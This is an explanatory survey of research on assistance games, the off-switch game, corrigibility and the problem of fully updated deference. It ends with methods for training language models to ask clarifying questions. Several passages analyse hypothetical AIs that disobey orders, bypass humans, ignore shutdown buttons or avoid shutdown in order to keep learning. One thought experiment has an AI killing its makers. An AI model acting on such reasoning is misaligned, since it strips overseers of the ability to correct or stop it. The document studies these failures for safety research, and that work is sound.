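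A designer can make the robot defer more readily by making it more uncertain, but it will then be worse at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer whose robot will serve customers she has never met, each of whom can give it a rough indication of what they want. She can increase the robot's uncertainty by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are. The researchers calculated that customers would benefit most when the robot's uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Exaggerating it reduced the benefit, more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

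### Obeying imperfect orders

The human in the off-switch game can only allow or block a single proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives orders over many rounds. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot obeys or does something else. The robot doesn't know her preferences, which stay fixed, but learns about them from her orders. She is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

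A small example shows why such a robot might disobey. A woman wants the same drink every morning, either coffee or tea, and she orders the right one 80% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which it is. She orders coffee three mornings in a row and then tea. Each order for coffee multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 4, and the order for tea divides them by 4, so the odds are now 16 to 1 that she wants coffee. The robot will be right about 94% of the time if it brings coffee, but only about 6% if it brings the tea she ordered.

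Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving them is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it serves her better on average by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience. But more mistakes also make her orders weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn enough to help her by disobeying.

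The proof assumes that the robot can represent whatever the woman cares about. If she orders tea because she has a cold, and the robot has no concept of colds, it will treat her order as a slip and bring coffee. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little if its model left out some features that mattered to the human. It could then do worse than a robot that always followed orders. When they gave it irrelevant features instead, it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient robot. They concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

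Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been its only order. A robot that estimates a person's preferences by finding those that best explain her orders should nearly always obey a single order, because that order is its only evidence. If the robot finds that it often wouldn't have obeyed, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps following orders. In the simulations, this helped when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues thought that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough.

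### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. An advanced AI may have more sensors than she does and think faster, so it may know things she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when both players have private information. They kept the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared, and found that the best joint plan can still require the AI to act without consulting her.

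In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and she knows which, but her AI assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job. It can see whether the code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0, but she can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

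| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she has to decide without knowing which type it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

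The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the plan is worth (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The improvement comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0. If the assistant asked about this code, she would refuse because, as far as she knows, it might crash her computer, but the assistant knows it won't. Nothing changes for legacy code on version 2.0, because she would have agreed to run it anyway.

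Garber and colleagues describe the assistant's choice to ask as a kind of message, because a woman who knows the plan can tell from the question that the code is modern. In this game she would give the same answers even if she missed the hint. They also studied humans who ignore such hints, and found that an AI can still have reason to bypass those humans.

The two extremes are simple. If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without any loss. If the AI knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to. One might expect that giving her more information would always move the AI towards deferring, but Garber and colleagues found a counterexample, in which the computer runs one of three versions and the code is of type A or B:

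| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, and the assistant does best by always asking. If she can see the whole number, she also agrees on version 1.1, because the code is worth 0.5 there on average. This is a good decision for type B code, but type A code does harm on version 1.1, and she still refuses it on version 1.0, where it would help. Running type A code without asking now works better than following her answers, so the assistant does that. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant defers less.

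### Who tells whom

Communication can solve the original file problem, but its effect on deference depends on who shares information. If the assistant can tell her which type of code it has, she will agree exactly when the code is compatible. The plan is then worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the most anyone could achieve, and the assistant always defers. If instead she tells the assistant which version she has, the plan is also worth 2, but the assistant can run the code or drop it on its own and never has to defer. An AI that asks good questions may therefore leave fewer decisions to people. Garber and colleagues proved the general result that an AI can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has seen, and never needs to defer if its human can report everything she has seen.

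Limited communication has a less predictable effect on how often the AI defers. In one game from Garber and colleagues, the AI sees one of three things, two of them rare and important. If the AI can't send messages, its best plan is to always defer. With two messages, it can do as well as possible by using them to tell the human which important case has come up and acting alone in the common case, so that neither message becomes ambiguous. With a third message, it could describe everything it sees and go back to always deferring. Restricting what the human can say isn't a reliable way to make the AI defer more either, since it makes the AI defer less in another of their games.

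In the model, the AI bypasses a person only when doing so earns more for her. Garber and colleagues argue that this is still a concern because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. For example, if the payoff penalizes only deleted files and crashes, an assistant that runs code without asking might score well while ignoring her wish to decide what runs on her computer. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like theirs occur in practice, and they assume a single round in which consulting the human is free.

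### Learning her tastes first

In most of these games, the designers give the robot its starting beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues added an earlier stage in which the human sends the robot a set of her past choices. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her taste from these comparisons and proposes a new recipe to replace the best one she knows. It can cook the new recipe, stick with the old one, or let her choose. Game theorists call this a signalling game, because a player with private information sends a message to one without it.

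The results match those of the original game:

| | The robot is certain of her taste | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

As in other assistance games, she has no reason to misreport her taste. The proof holds even if she can't tell two similar risottos apart. If she instead makes random mistakes, a misleading message could occasionally help her in a single round by offsetting one of them. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over many rounds but leave the proof to later work.

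Even a small penalty for consulting her breaks the tie in the table, so a robot that is certain of her taste will never defer, even if she never errs. An uncertain robot may still defer, but in the earlier example with stakes of 10 and −10, a penalty above 4 would make it act alone. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch working shouldn't penalise the robot for contacting them.

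They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, using four different estimation methods. One method kept a single best estimate of her taste, and a robot using it never deferred. This follows almost directly from the setup, because such a robot allows for mistakes in her choices but ignores the possibility that its estimate is wrong. The other three methods tracked how uncertain the estimate was, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The approximations that needed less computation led to much the same decisions as the most accurate method, which needed the most.

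## When an AI has learned enough, or learned wrongly, and stops asking

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the person's choice tells it something it doesn't know. If it could find that out some other way, it would no longer need her to choose. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page by Yudkowsky, turns this into an objection to relying on value uncertainty for safety. *Fully updated deference* is the objection that an AI deferring only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it can. The argument has five steps:

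1. The AI is unsure which utility function is correct, and believes that humans know something about it that it doesn't.
2. It therefore expects them to serve the correct function better without it than it could by guessing, so it lets them shut it down.
3. But if what humans do depends on the correct function, the AI can learn about that function by observing them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, they know nothing more that would help it, and it has no further reason to defer.
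5. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can later act on what it will learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen part of the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that they had pointed out that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide.

### The sixth option

In Arbital's example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, and no single outcome scores well on all three. It comes to favour U1 and starts acting on it. When it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it takes this as evidence against U1 and now considers U2 and U3 equally likely.

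Suppose the AI's best outcome by U2 scores 100 on U2 and 0 on U3, and its best outcome by U3 scores 0 on U2 and 100 on U3. An even compromise scores 50 on each. Humans are less capable than the AI, but they pursue something close to the correct function and reach 60 by themselves.

| What the AI does | Score if U2 is correct | Score if U3 is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with U1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
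| Switches to U2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to U3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromises | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves it to the humans | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is correct, then acts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Shutting down is the best of the first five options, even though the AI is more capable than the humans, because the humans would aim at the right target and the AI would be guessing. The sixth option is better still, even if the AI expects to identify the right function only seven times in ten, because the option is then worth 70.

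Making the AI more uncertain doesn't change this. With ten equally likely candidates, a guess would be worth only 10, so the AI would shut down rather than guess even if the humans could reach only 11. But if it expects to find out which candidate is right, staying on is still worth 100.

So far one of the candidates has been correct. Suppose instead that people really value V, which is not one of the three. The AI watches them, decides that U2 fits their behaviour best, and scores 100 on U2. The result may be worth nothing according to V. More evidence can't correct the mistake, because V started with a probability of zero and Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero.

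In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an imaginary conversation with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers try to switch it off, arguing that they know the right colour and it doesn't. It asks them what the colour is, and they honestly answer red. The AI believes them and, since it has no other reason to keep them alive, kills them and makes red paperclips.

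The off-switch proof avoids the sixth option partly because the game ends after one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but not whether the second is. If it thinks the second is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a round, staying on to ask about it is worth an average of 49.5 over the remaining 99 rounds, while shutting off is worth 0. So the robot ignores the instruction and asks about the second action.

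A simple repair is to let the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut off". If she chooses "shut off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that its other actions are no good either. This works if she is rational and the robot's model of her is right.

### Trying to keep the AI uncertain

Designers might try to build an AI that believes it can never find out which candidate utility function is correct. Arbital argues that this undermines the case for deference. The AI defers only if it expects humans to act in a way that suits U2 if U2 is correct, and U3 if U3 is correct. But then it could learn which is correct by watching them. If humans would act the same way in both cases, and this would score reasonably well on both functions, the AI could probably find something that scores even higher on both.

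Lastly, the AI may be uncertain about something that is unrelated to human behaviour and that no observation can resolve, like the coin in the exploded box. It then has no reason to defer, even at the start.

*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an agent's caution depends on how much it expects to learn about its utility function, not on how uncertain it is. If an agent considers two candidate utility functions equally likely and expects to find out tomorrow which is right, its expected information gain is one bit. If the answer was in a box that has exploded, the agent is just as uncertain, but its expected gain is zero. The post adds that expected information gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as an agent acts and learns.

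The AI also has a reason to protect its learning rule. If its designers notice that its rule for inferring human values will lead it to the wrong values, and try to replace the rule, the AI will judge the replacement by the values its current rule defines. It will resist for the same reason an AI with fixed goals would. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes learning what people value as the easy step, since even an AI that meant to deceive them would want to know. The hard step is to specify a rule that makes the AI pursue what it has learned. Aliens would use the same Bayesian updating in their AIs, but a different rule for whose values to follow.

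### If the AI has learned the right values

An AI that stops deferring because it has worked out what people want may do no harm. For this reason, a commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* didn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. The commenter argued that if designers could solve the problems of specifying the AI's beliefs, it would be fine for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down, and called such a system "aligned but not corrigible". Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave alone, and denies only that the rule would make the AI accept correction.

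In the example, staying on is worth 100 whether U2 or U3 is correct, so a person who understood the situation wouldn't press the button. If someone still reaches for it, an AI with the right candidates concludes that they have made a mistake, and it is usually right. An AI whose candidates exclude V has to draw the same conclusion, because it assigns probability zero to the only other explanation.

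This suggests that fully updated deference is better seen as a result of two other dangers than as a separate one. One is that the AI's prior, meaning its starting probabilities, excludes the truth. The other is that the AI forms false beliefs in some other way, perhaps because developers selected it for getting things done rather than for accuracy. Both can make other designs fail too. Defenders of assistance games can add that an AI with a great deal at stake would spend a long time studying what people want. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on a single doubt would use only a millionth of its time. There is also so much evidence for some facts about human preferences, such as that people don't want to be killed, that an AI would have to misread people very badly to miss them.

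I think this reply succeeds against the claim that learning itself makes an AI dangerous.

It is much less useful to anyone who wanted deference as a safeguard, because people most need a safeguard when the AI has learned the wrong thing.

### A sign error

Ryan Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. An AI can choose a safe option worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, but the AI considers the two values equally likely. The human recommends an option, and a working AI uses her recommendation to infer θ.

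In one case out of ten, however, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty AI believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she recommends.

| | Working AI (90%) | Faulty AI (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 |

The last case comes up 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the average, bringing it to about −1.05, so the human would do better not to switch the AI on. Adding a shutdown button after the risky choice doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain by continuing and ignores the button. The AI is uncertain about θ all along, and it learns about θ from the human's instructions, but no answer about θ could change what it does, because its mistake is in a part of the formula that it has no doubts about.

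Carey then considers an AI with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The human gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can find a way around the shutdown button, it will use it, and the average falls below zero again.

Two possible patches don't reliably work either. If the AI gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gets a payoff of 0. If the reward exactly equals what the AI would have expected from continuing, the outcome depends on trivial details. The AI leaves the button alone if bypassing it would slightly reduce its reward, but bypasses it if it can gain slightly more reward by using the button's parts.

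Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss, so the example shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Still, the off-switch theorems assume the AI's beliefs are correct, and one wrong character was enough to violate that assumption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the way these agents treat correction is a feature, as in Milli and colleagues' work, or a bug, as in Carey's.

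### When the AI can't represent what people want

An AI can also go wrong without any bug in its code. Milli and colleagues describe a robot choosing among three actions. The first scores −1 on both features the robot knows about, the second 0 and the third 1. Under any preference the robot can represent, either the first or third action is best, or all three are equally good. If a person orders the second action because of something the robot has no concept of, the robot cannot explain the order as her best choice, and may disobey from the first round.

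Their test for missing features catches some of these cases. In it, the robot checks whether it would have obeyed each early order. Carey describes a case that the test misses. Suppose a person always picks the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as the same action. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot can ignore shutdown instructions forever while believing that it obeys them.

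Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the off-switch paper, accepted much of this in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that many failures come from missing features, citing Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. A robot that lacks an important feature and optimises anyway can end up "confidently wrong". His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether such a robot could tell a person who is being irrational from one who knows about something it can't see. Hadfield-Menell replied that in at least some cases it can't, because the same behaviour can fit either a strange preference or a strange way of pursuing an ordinary one.

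Like Milli and colleagues, he concluded that a robot should mostly obey until its designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features. A robot given a wider range of possible preferences to consider would also mostly obey, because it would need more information from people before it could be useful.

A wrong model of how people behave can do as much damage as a missing feature. One contributor to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it decides she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. If it thinks a vanilla lover is twice as likely to protest as a chocolate lover, each protest it treats as independent evidence doubles the odds in favour of vanilla, and twenty multiply them by about a million. Another commenter pointed out that human irrationality needn't cause this problem if the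 AI knows exactly how people are irrational.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on the objection. Alexander had written that even if designers could make an AI infer people's values, they would still have to get the inference rules right. Russell answered that this was real progress. He compared it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm does much more than restate the problem. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI will still refuse to shut down, even though it got those values by studying humans.

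Russell also disputed the sixth option. He argued that an AI that could still learn something important would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no reason to object to "do nothing and keep observing" if it is completely harmless. If it might do harm, for instance by using up scarce resources, the off-switch argument applies to it too, and the AI should ask whether it may continue. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and that it can predict this point and defend itself in advance.

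Russell's answer is right if the AI's model of humans is correct. Such a model represents humans as objecting to further observation only when they have a reason, so the AI would take their objections seriously. His answer fails for an AI that has already decided objections are mistakes.

Russell thought the objection assumed its conclusion by making the AI completely certain of a terrible goal. That could happen only if its designers had assigned probability zero to every other goal. He agreed that an AI with a fixed, known goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He added that if the AI's final goal was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without the AI.

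How much harm a slightly wrong AI would do depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Suppose people need ten things and life is worthless if any one is missing. An AI that knows about nine has learned 90% of the list, but if it takes every resource away from the tenth, people are left with nothing of value. Russell was measuring the error by the result, and assumed it would be small. Yudkowsky worries that any learning rule people can currently write down would end far from human values and destroy everything people care about. He didn't prove this. Alexander thought Russell's arguments made sense unless the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct, in which case Yudkowsky's did.

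### Never ruling out the truth

Russell's position requires a prior that gives the truth some probability. Even a very small probability can be enough. If the odds against V start at a million to one, and each thing people do is twice as likely under V as under the alternatives, twenty observations bring the odds to about even.

In theory, designers could include every utility function that a computer program can express. But Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so a real system would need shortcuts, and each could rule something out. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one contributor suggests using several models of human behaviour, since no single model will be exactly right. The AI may not need to identify V precisely. A household robot, for example, can be useful without knowing the ideal cleaning schedule.

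Arbital discusses a different kind of doubt. People who shut down an AI often believe that it would reach the wrong conclusion even after considering all the evidence, including their wish to shut it down. The AI would have to believe this about itself, but an ordinary reasoner that learns of a flaw in its conclusions corrects them and then trusts the corrected version. The closest parallel Arbital offers is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whatever the man decides, he then has reason to think he chose wrongly. Nobody has shown how to use this kind of doubt to design an AI that shuts down.

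### Deference without uncertainty

The alternative is to make the AI corrigible regardless of what it still has to learn. In 2015 Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible AI should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system was full of errors. The AI would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought this might be feasible within an assistance game but didn't show how.

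He returned to the question in *Human Control* (2023), which gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would want it to. The agent must know what she values and what she has observed, and must be able to control its own shutdown. She must not ask for shutdown unnecessarily. Here the agent's knowledge of her values supports shutdown instead of undermining it, but only because the conditions require that knowledge to be correct.

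*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate scores, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If waiting scores 1, acting without approval scores −1, and this score has a weight of 100, then acting without approval lowers the AI's total by 200. If the task score has a weight of 1 and ranges from −10 to 10, doing the task better can make up at most 20 of that. The weights must also prevent the other scores from making up the difference. The AI therefore keeps waiting for approval even after it has learned exactly what the human wants.

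Nayebi proved that such an AI always waits in a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game, and extended the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create copies of themselves. The proof also covers scores that the AI has learned imperfectly, and its upper limit on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors. But if the most heavily weighted score had its sign reversed, the error would be so large that the limit would guarantee nothing. Nayebi also proved that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting where the AI can tamper with its own reward and the reward mistakenly favours some catastrophes.

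*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. It contrasts this with the off-switch result, which holds only if the AI is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to ensure that. If the method works as intended, an AI that has learned the wrong goal would still accept updates.

An AI that always defers to humans, however certain it is, will wait for approval even from the toddler in the self-driving car, and will ask about things it already knows. Nayebi showed that a corrigible AI can still do harm on average, and that an AI need not be corrigible to do good on average. The proof that people benefit from the five-score design assumes that shutdown itself is not harmful on average, and that the human always switches the AI off when her information suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown.

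## Language models: why they guess, and how they are trained to ask

Robots in assistance games ask questions because their designers give them the goal of doing what a person wants and probabilities for what that might be. Developers don't write such probabilities into a chatbot built on a large language model. They train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to produce replies that score well. Whether the chatbot asks about an unclear request depends largely on how this further training scores clarifying questions.

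### One vote per rater

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the model writes two or more replies to the same request and a person picks the best. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

`1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))`

so each of two replies with equal scores should win half the time. The developers then adjust the language model until its replies tend to score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

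Suppose raters compare two replies to the manager who wants "the Tuesday meeting" cancelled: "I've cancelled the budget meeting" and "Which meeting do you mean?" Each rater imagines being the manager, and 70% of them have the budget meeting in mind. The question is worth 8 to every rater. The guess is worth 10 to the 70%, who pick it, and −20 to the other 30%, who pick the question. The guess wins by 70 votes to 30, even though it is worth only 1 on average. A reward model that fits these votes scores the guess 0.85 higher than the question (the natural logarithm of 70/30), and the language model learns to guess.

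The votes record which reply each rater prefers, but not by how much. A guess therefore wins whenever it is right more than half the time, even though the manager would be better off with a question unless the assistant was at least about 93% confident. Real raters may favour guessing even more. They often didn't write the request themselves, so they may not notice that it could mean something else. They also compare single replies, so they don't see the better answer that a question would lead to a turn later. This tendency isn't inevitable, because developers can tell raters to reward a good question.

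Training without raters can have the same effect. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that developers typically train and test deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write reports, on fully specified questions. An agent trained only on such questions has no chance to learn when to ask.

### Judging a question by what follows

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people at the same points in recorded conversations. The models checked less often for mutual understanding, for example by asking clarifying questions, and tended to presume it instead. Training on preference data made these checks less frequent.

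Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi suspected that the way raters judge replies was to blame. Their 2024 paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed judging a question by the reply it leads to. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), the method simulates users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request, lets each of them answer the clarifying question, and prefers the question that best helps the model recover what each one meant. If seven of ten simulated managers mean the budget meeting, guessing that meeting satisfies seven, but asking satisfies all ten once they have answered, so the question now wins the comparison.

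Two other early remedies did not change the rating system. CLAM (2022) uses a few examples in the prompt to steer a language model, without changing its weights. It has the model classify a request as ambiguous or clear, then prompts it to ask a question only if the request is ambiguous. STaR-GATE (2024) has a model practise on simulated conversations, keeps those that make a good final response more probable, and trains the model on them. It judges each conversation as a whole, so if a conversation contains one useful question and two useless ones, the training doesn't identify which one helped.

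### CIGAsk: two rewards

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) set out to reward each question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a small open model, Qwen2.5, in conversations with a user simulated by a larger model, GPT-4o, which has access to the user's intended meaning. At each step, Qwen2.5 can think, ask or answer. Its final answer earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer. Two further rewards train the model in how and when to ask.

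In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table in front of the model has a figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user means 2019. To score a question about this, Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model, one that doesn't change during training:

1. They give the frozen copy the conversation, including the user's reply, and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer.
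2. They delete the user's reply and measure the probability again.
3. They subtract the logarithm of the probability in step 2 from the logarithm of the probability in step 1.
4. They limit the result to between −0.5 and 2, and multiply it by 0.3.

Suppose the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply triples the probability of the correct figure, from 30% to 90%. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the question scores 0.33. If the model instead asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 30% and the question scores zero. In Li and colleagues' test, a model that asked the vague question then gave a wrong total, while the CIGAsk model asked about the period and got the right figure.

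Using a frozen copy matters because a model that graded its own questions would change the grading as it learned. When Li and colleagues let the model grade itself, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did the grading.

This first reward can't teach a model that never asks, because it only scores questions. The other reward is a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation, based on a label in the training data that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

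| | The model asked | The model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Missing an ambiguity therefore lowers the reward by 0.6 compared with asking, while a needless question lowers it by 0.3. If the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking gives an average bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) and not asking gives −0.3p. Considering only this bonus, the model should ask whenever p is above one third.

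Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed. They used 1,952 requests from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables:

| Rewards in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Information reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

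The bonus is the main reason the model asks, and the information reward makes its questions more useful. Simpler methods did worse. A model told to ask before every answer scored 0.177, below the 0.312 of one that always answered at once. A model that could choose whether to ask did so on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. A model trained on about 1,300 example conversations containing clarifying questions never asked any.

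The bonus also encourages unnecessary questions, as one would expect of a separate reward for asking. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly three out of five of the model's questions would go to users whose requests were already clear. On ordinary trivia, which wasn't part of its training, the model asked for clarification on only 5.6% of questions. The method also needs someone to label each training request, and a simulated user who always cooperates.

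### CLEAT: would the agent have managed anyway?

A question can precede a good result without having caused it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller which airline she prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when she needs to arrive would.

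CLEAT measures this by running the same conversation several times from the same point, with the same simulated user. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as normal, which may include asking something later. The value of the question is the difference between the two groups' average scores. If two runs with the question score 0.7 and 0.9, and two without it score 0.2 and 0.4, the question is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

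A small additional network, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation. In use, it considers up to six pieces of missing information and asks about the one with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent trains on the same runs, so it also learns to use the answers. One simulated traveller said she wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained model chose an itinerary on a single airline.

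CLEAT measures how much an answer helps the agent with its current abilities, whereas the value of information in decision theory assumes that the agent will make the best use of whatever it learns. For an agent that ignores answers, every question has no value. As the agent improves, the value of a question can rise because the agent uses answers better, or fall because it performs better without them, so the controller has to keep learning too. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell in all six settings, by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

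They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and tested it on IN3, a set of instructions, some vague and some complete. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both kinds, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, up from 65.7% before training. A model from the same family, more than three times the size but without this training, was right 70.1% of the time. Because the trained model's overall figure is lower than its figure for vague instructions, it must have asked needless questions on more than 16% of the complete ones.

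A model that asks questions may still not learn everything it needs. The trained model recovered 67.6% of the missing details in the vague instructions, weighted by importance, up from 54.3% before training. On a harder set of problems with information removed, it found out everything it needed in only 34.9% of cases but answered 48.4% correctly, so some of the correct answers must have involved a lucky guess.

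### A test with people

CIGAsk and CLEAT relied on simulated users. M R and colleagues also trained their assistant with simulated users, but then tested it on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a model, Qwen3-8B, question a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description.

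When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training improved the model's questions and not its guesses. The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than there were hidden details and recovered less.

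In the study with people, 76 participants each tried to recreate six pictures by describing them to an assistant, which then asked up to 15 questions, stopping when the participant no longer wanted to answer. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and their images were closer to the originals, by a statistically clear but small margin. M R and colleagues point out that the participants could look at the target picture throughout. People who are still working out what they want may be harder to question.

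### Do current systems notice?

These methods show that small models can learn to ask, but tests of larger and more widely used models suggest that most still guessed in 2026. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), by Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie, found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when prompted to look for ambiguity, but often answer it directly anyway. Giving them retrieved documents made this worse.

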